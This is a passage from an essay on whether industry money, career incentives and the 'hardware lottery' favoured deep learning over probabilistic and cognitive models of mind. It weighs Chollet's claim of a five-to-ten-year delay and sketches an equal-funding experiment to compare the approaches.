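Industry money affects which methods researchers use, partly by changing their career options. A student who can train large networks can choose between a university post and a much better-paid company job, while a student who writes Bayesian models of infants' reasoning has fewer offers. Universities also lose teachers when professors leave for companies. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006.

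Limited access to computing has a similar effect. In Canada, academics' demand for graphics processors on the national research network had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the network could meet only a fifth of that demand. Researchers without enough computing power can work with a company, study a model that a company has released, or choose a problem that needs little computing. The first two options lead them towards methods companies already use. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that concentration can reduce competition in research itself.

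Conferences reward results that other people can compare quickly. Reviewers can easily judge a paper that raises the score on a popular benchmark, but researchers who propose an unfamiliar approach with a mediocre score have to persuade them that it will improve. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. Everyone would benefit from having the alternative later, so no individual has much reason to work on it.

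Khanbayov and Kurban unintentionally provide an example when they advise researchers to choose a topic that appeared in the last three years, is growing at least 2.5-fold a year and has already reached several conferences. Anyone who followed this advice would have avoided neural networks in the 1990s and would avoid probabilistic models of mind today.

### The hardware lottery

A research idea can also succeed because it fits existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery".

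Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to running them. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications, nearly all of which could happen at the same time. An ordinary processor does only a few at once and repeatedly has to wait for data from memory. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation, do thousands of simple operations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

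The available software and hardware had earlier favored symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but are awkward for writing neural networks. Several of the special computers of the 1980s were designed for these languages.

Much probabilistic modelling is poorly suited to graphics processors, unlike neural networks. A common way to search for good hypotheses is to start with one, make a small random change, decide whether to keep it, and repeat. Each step depends on the one before, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once can't simply run 10,000 steps at the same time. Programs that represent different hypotheses may also need different instructions, while graphics processors are fastest when every part does the same thing. Running many separate searches in parallel helps, but it doesn't shorten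 each search.

Specialised chips may have made such disadvantages worse. Hooker describes capsule networks, which were designed to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators built for standard networks. A new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI: chips optimised for transformers could hold back models that write by gradually refining a whole passage.

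Researchers aren't entirely limited to the chips that already exist. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is still in development, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. This is sensible advice for a group with good contacts and several years of funding.

Neural networks had a poor record for decades, until chips developed for computer graphics happened to suit them. AI companies began designing their own chips only after neural networks had started to succeed. This hardware lottery complicates both the claim that industry chose deep learning and deprived other approaches of funding, and the claim that neural networks succeeded on merit alone.

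### The claim of a five-to-ten-year delay

People were complaining about crowding out well before ChatGPT. In 2019, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* described a fear that deep learning had "sucked energy away" from other lines of research. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said new students were "very seduced" by it. Yoshua Bengio, who had just shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was telling young researchers not to accept his generation's ideas without question. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, replied that the data supported continuing success but that nobody could tell how far it would go.

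Etzioni's answer looks right in hindsight. Domingos expected deep learning alone to produce another 20 years of advances, so he worried about what would come after them.

In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that it had led other companies to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement over language models had drawn attention and money away from everything else. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in October 2026 as a criticism of the industry's enthusiasm for language models, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

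Both of his reasons have some support. Companies do publish less about how they train their models, and papers on language models have multiplied. His estimate of the delay has less support. ChatGPT was only a year and a half old when Chollet spoke, so most of a five-year delay would still have been in the future. The estimate also depends on when AGI would have arrived without OpenAI, and Chollet gave no method for working that out. His claim also assumed that language models were largely a detour. Since then, systems built on them have gone from failing his ARC puzzles and games to nearly perfect scores. This is strong evidence that language models were not a dead end, though another route might still have been faster.

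### Whether the money followed the results

The most natural defence of industry is that companies invested in deep learning because it worked. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, and Google bought their company the following year. Neural network research had relied largely on public money while it was unpopular. On this account, cognitive science lost a fair contest because its models didn't scale.

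The history supports the first part of this defence. But once investors arrived, the contest was no longer equal, because their money bought chips, software and trained people, which made the next result easier to get. Klinger and colleagues compare the process to the petrol engine's victory over steam and electric cars. A method can deserve its first success even if much of its later lead comes from the investment that followed. Fletcher and Khan similarly warn against assuming that today's commercial AI was inevitable.

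Companies haven't ignored cognitive science, either. They have repeatedly funded it or hired the people who do it:

- Uber bought Geometric Intelligence in 2016. Gary Marcus had founded it with colleagues who included Zoubin Ghahramani, a leading expert on Bayesian machine learning. Uber's laboratory then released Pyro, a language for writing probabilistic programs, which it developed with the Stanford cognitive scientist Noah Goodman. Uber closed the laboratory in 2020.
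- IBM promised $240 million over ten years for a joint laboratory with MIT in 2017. Tenenbaum has worked with its researchers on neurosymbolic systems.
- Vicarious, founded in 2010, built a probabilistic vision system inspired by the brain and attracted investors such as Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. The system could read distorted letters after seeing few examples. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought the business in 2022.
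- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Jessica Hamrick, who helped to write the account of intuitive physics in the Bayesian textbook, works there too.

Chollet himself started a company, Ndea, with Mike Knoop in 2025 to combine deep learning with a search for programs.

These examples show that cognitive science could get some money from industry, but not that it got enough, or for long enough. Uber's laboratory lasted less than four years, far less time than neural networks needed. A company may also hire a cognitive scientist to improve a language model rather than to pursue cognitive science.

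### What is known about funding for cognitive models

The available evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to publish a total for spending on probabilistic models of mind or a count of the people who work on them. The AI Index charts robotics and evolutionary computation, among other topics, but not Bayesian or cognitive modelling.

Conference attendance is one rough indicator of crowding out. In 2025 NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, had 26,380 participants. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, long a home for probabilistic methods, had 390, and the main conference on representing knowledge in symbols had 180. Stanford HAI describes attendance at such small meetings as stable, so they have not shrunk as larger conferences have grown. The indicator is rough because probabilistic research also appears at NeurIPS, and many of the people who model human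 thought go to psychology conferences instead.

Public agencies have made some grants that are large for psychology but tiny by the standards of companies that train language models. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation gave $25 million to a new Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, with Tenenbaum among its leaders. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme to give machines the common sense of an 18-month-old child, drawing on studies of infants.

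Political support for such grants has become less certain. For the 2026 financial year, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused and gave it $8.75 billion. In 2025 the foundation also cancelled more than a thousand existing grants, many of them for education. These figures don't measure how much funding cognitive modelling gained or lost, but a small field that depends on public grants is more exposed to such decisions than one with commercial customers.

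The wider programme is still active. Fellous and colleagues want new training schemes that combine biology, cognitive science and engineering, and suggest that some projects would need to be organised on the scale of particle physics at CERN. They also propose looking for "paradigm cartels", which reflects much the same concern about crowding out. They argue for investment in their report but don't measure how much investment the field has been denied.

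### What a fair comparison would require

The claim that cognitive approaches would have done better with equal support is a counterfactual. No one can observe what would have happened if probabilistic models had received billions of dollars, and chips suited to them, from about 2012 onwards. Hooker similarly says that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

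The yearly ARC contests are close to a fair test in one respect, since every entry runs on the same limited hardware. But the leading teams can start with language models that companies have already spent enormous sums on training, while a purely symbolic system such as AlexNot has had no such investment.

A better experiment would look something like this:

1. A funder would recruit several teams for each approach, because a single team might fail through bad luck or bad management. Some would use large neural networks, some probabilistic programs, and some a combination.
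2. Every team would get the same budget for salaries and computing for at least five years, and could choose its own chips. Part of the money would go to engineers who adapt software to the hardware.
3. The teams would share the same training data. They would have to record any knowledge they wrote in by hand and the hours it took, and any pretrained model they used would count against their budget at its full cost.
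4. Independent researchers would set the final tasks in secret. The tasks would cover many subjects, so that a system as narrow as the one that learned handwritten characters couldn't win.
5. Each team would build its system at several sizes, and the judges would compare how fast performance improved as well as the final scores.

The last step matters because the best method at a small scale may not be the best at a large one. Suppose a probabilistic system scores 60 with a small amount of computing and gains 2 points each time that amount grows tenfold, while a neural network starts at 30 and gains 10. The network would overtake it only after computing had grown about 5,600-fold. Researchers who ran only a small experiment would pick the wrong method, and those who ran a large one might too if the trends changed at still larger scales.

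Even this experiment wouldn't make up for the past, because neural networks would start with decades of accumulated tools and know-how that five years of funding couldn't give their rivals. If the probabilistic teams lost, their supporters could still blame that head start. But if they came close, or improved faster as they grew, that would be the first good evidence that a lack of money had held them back.
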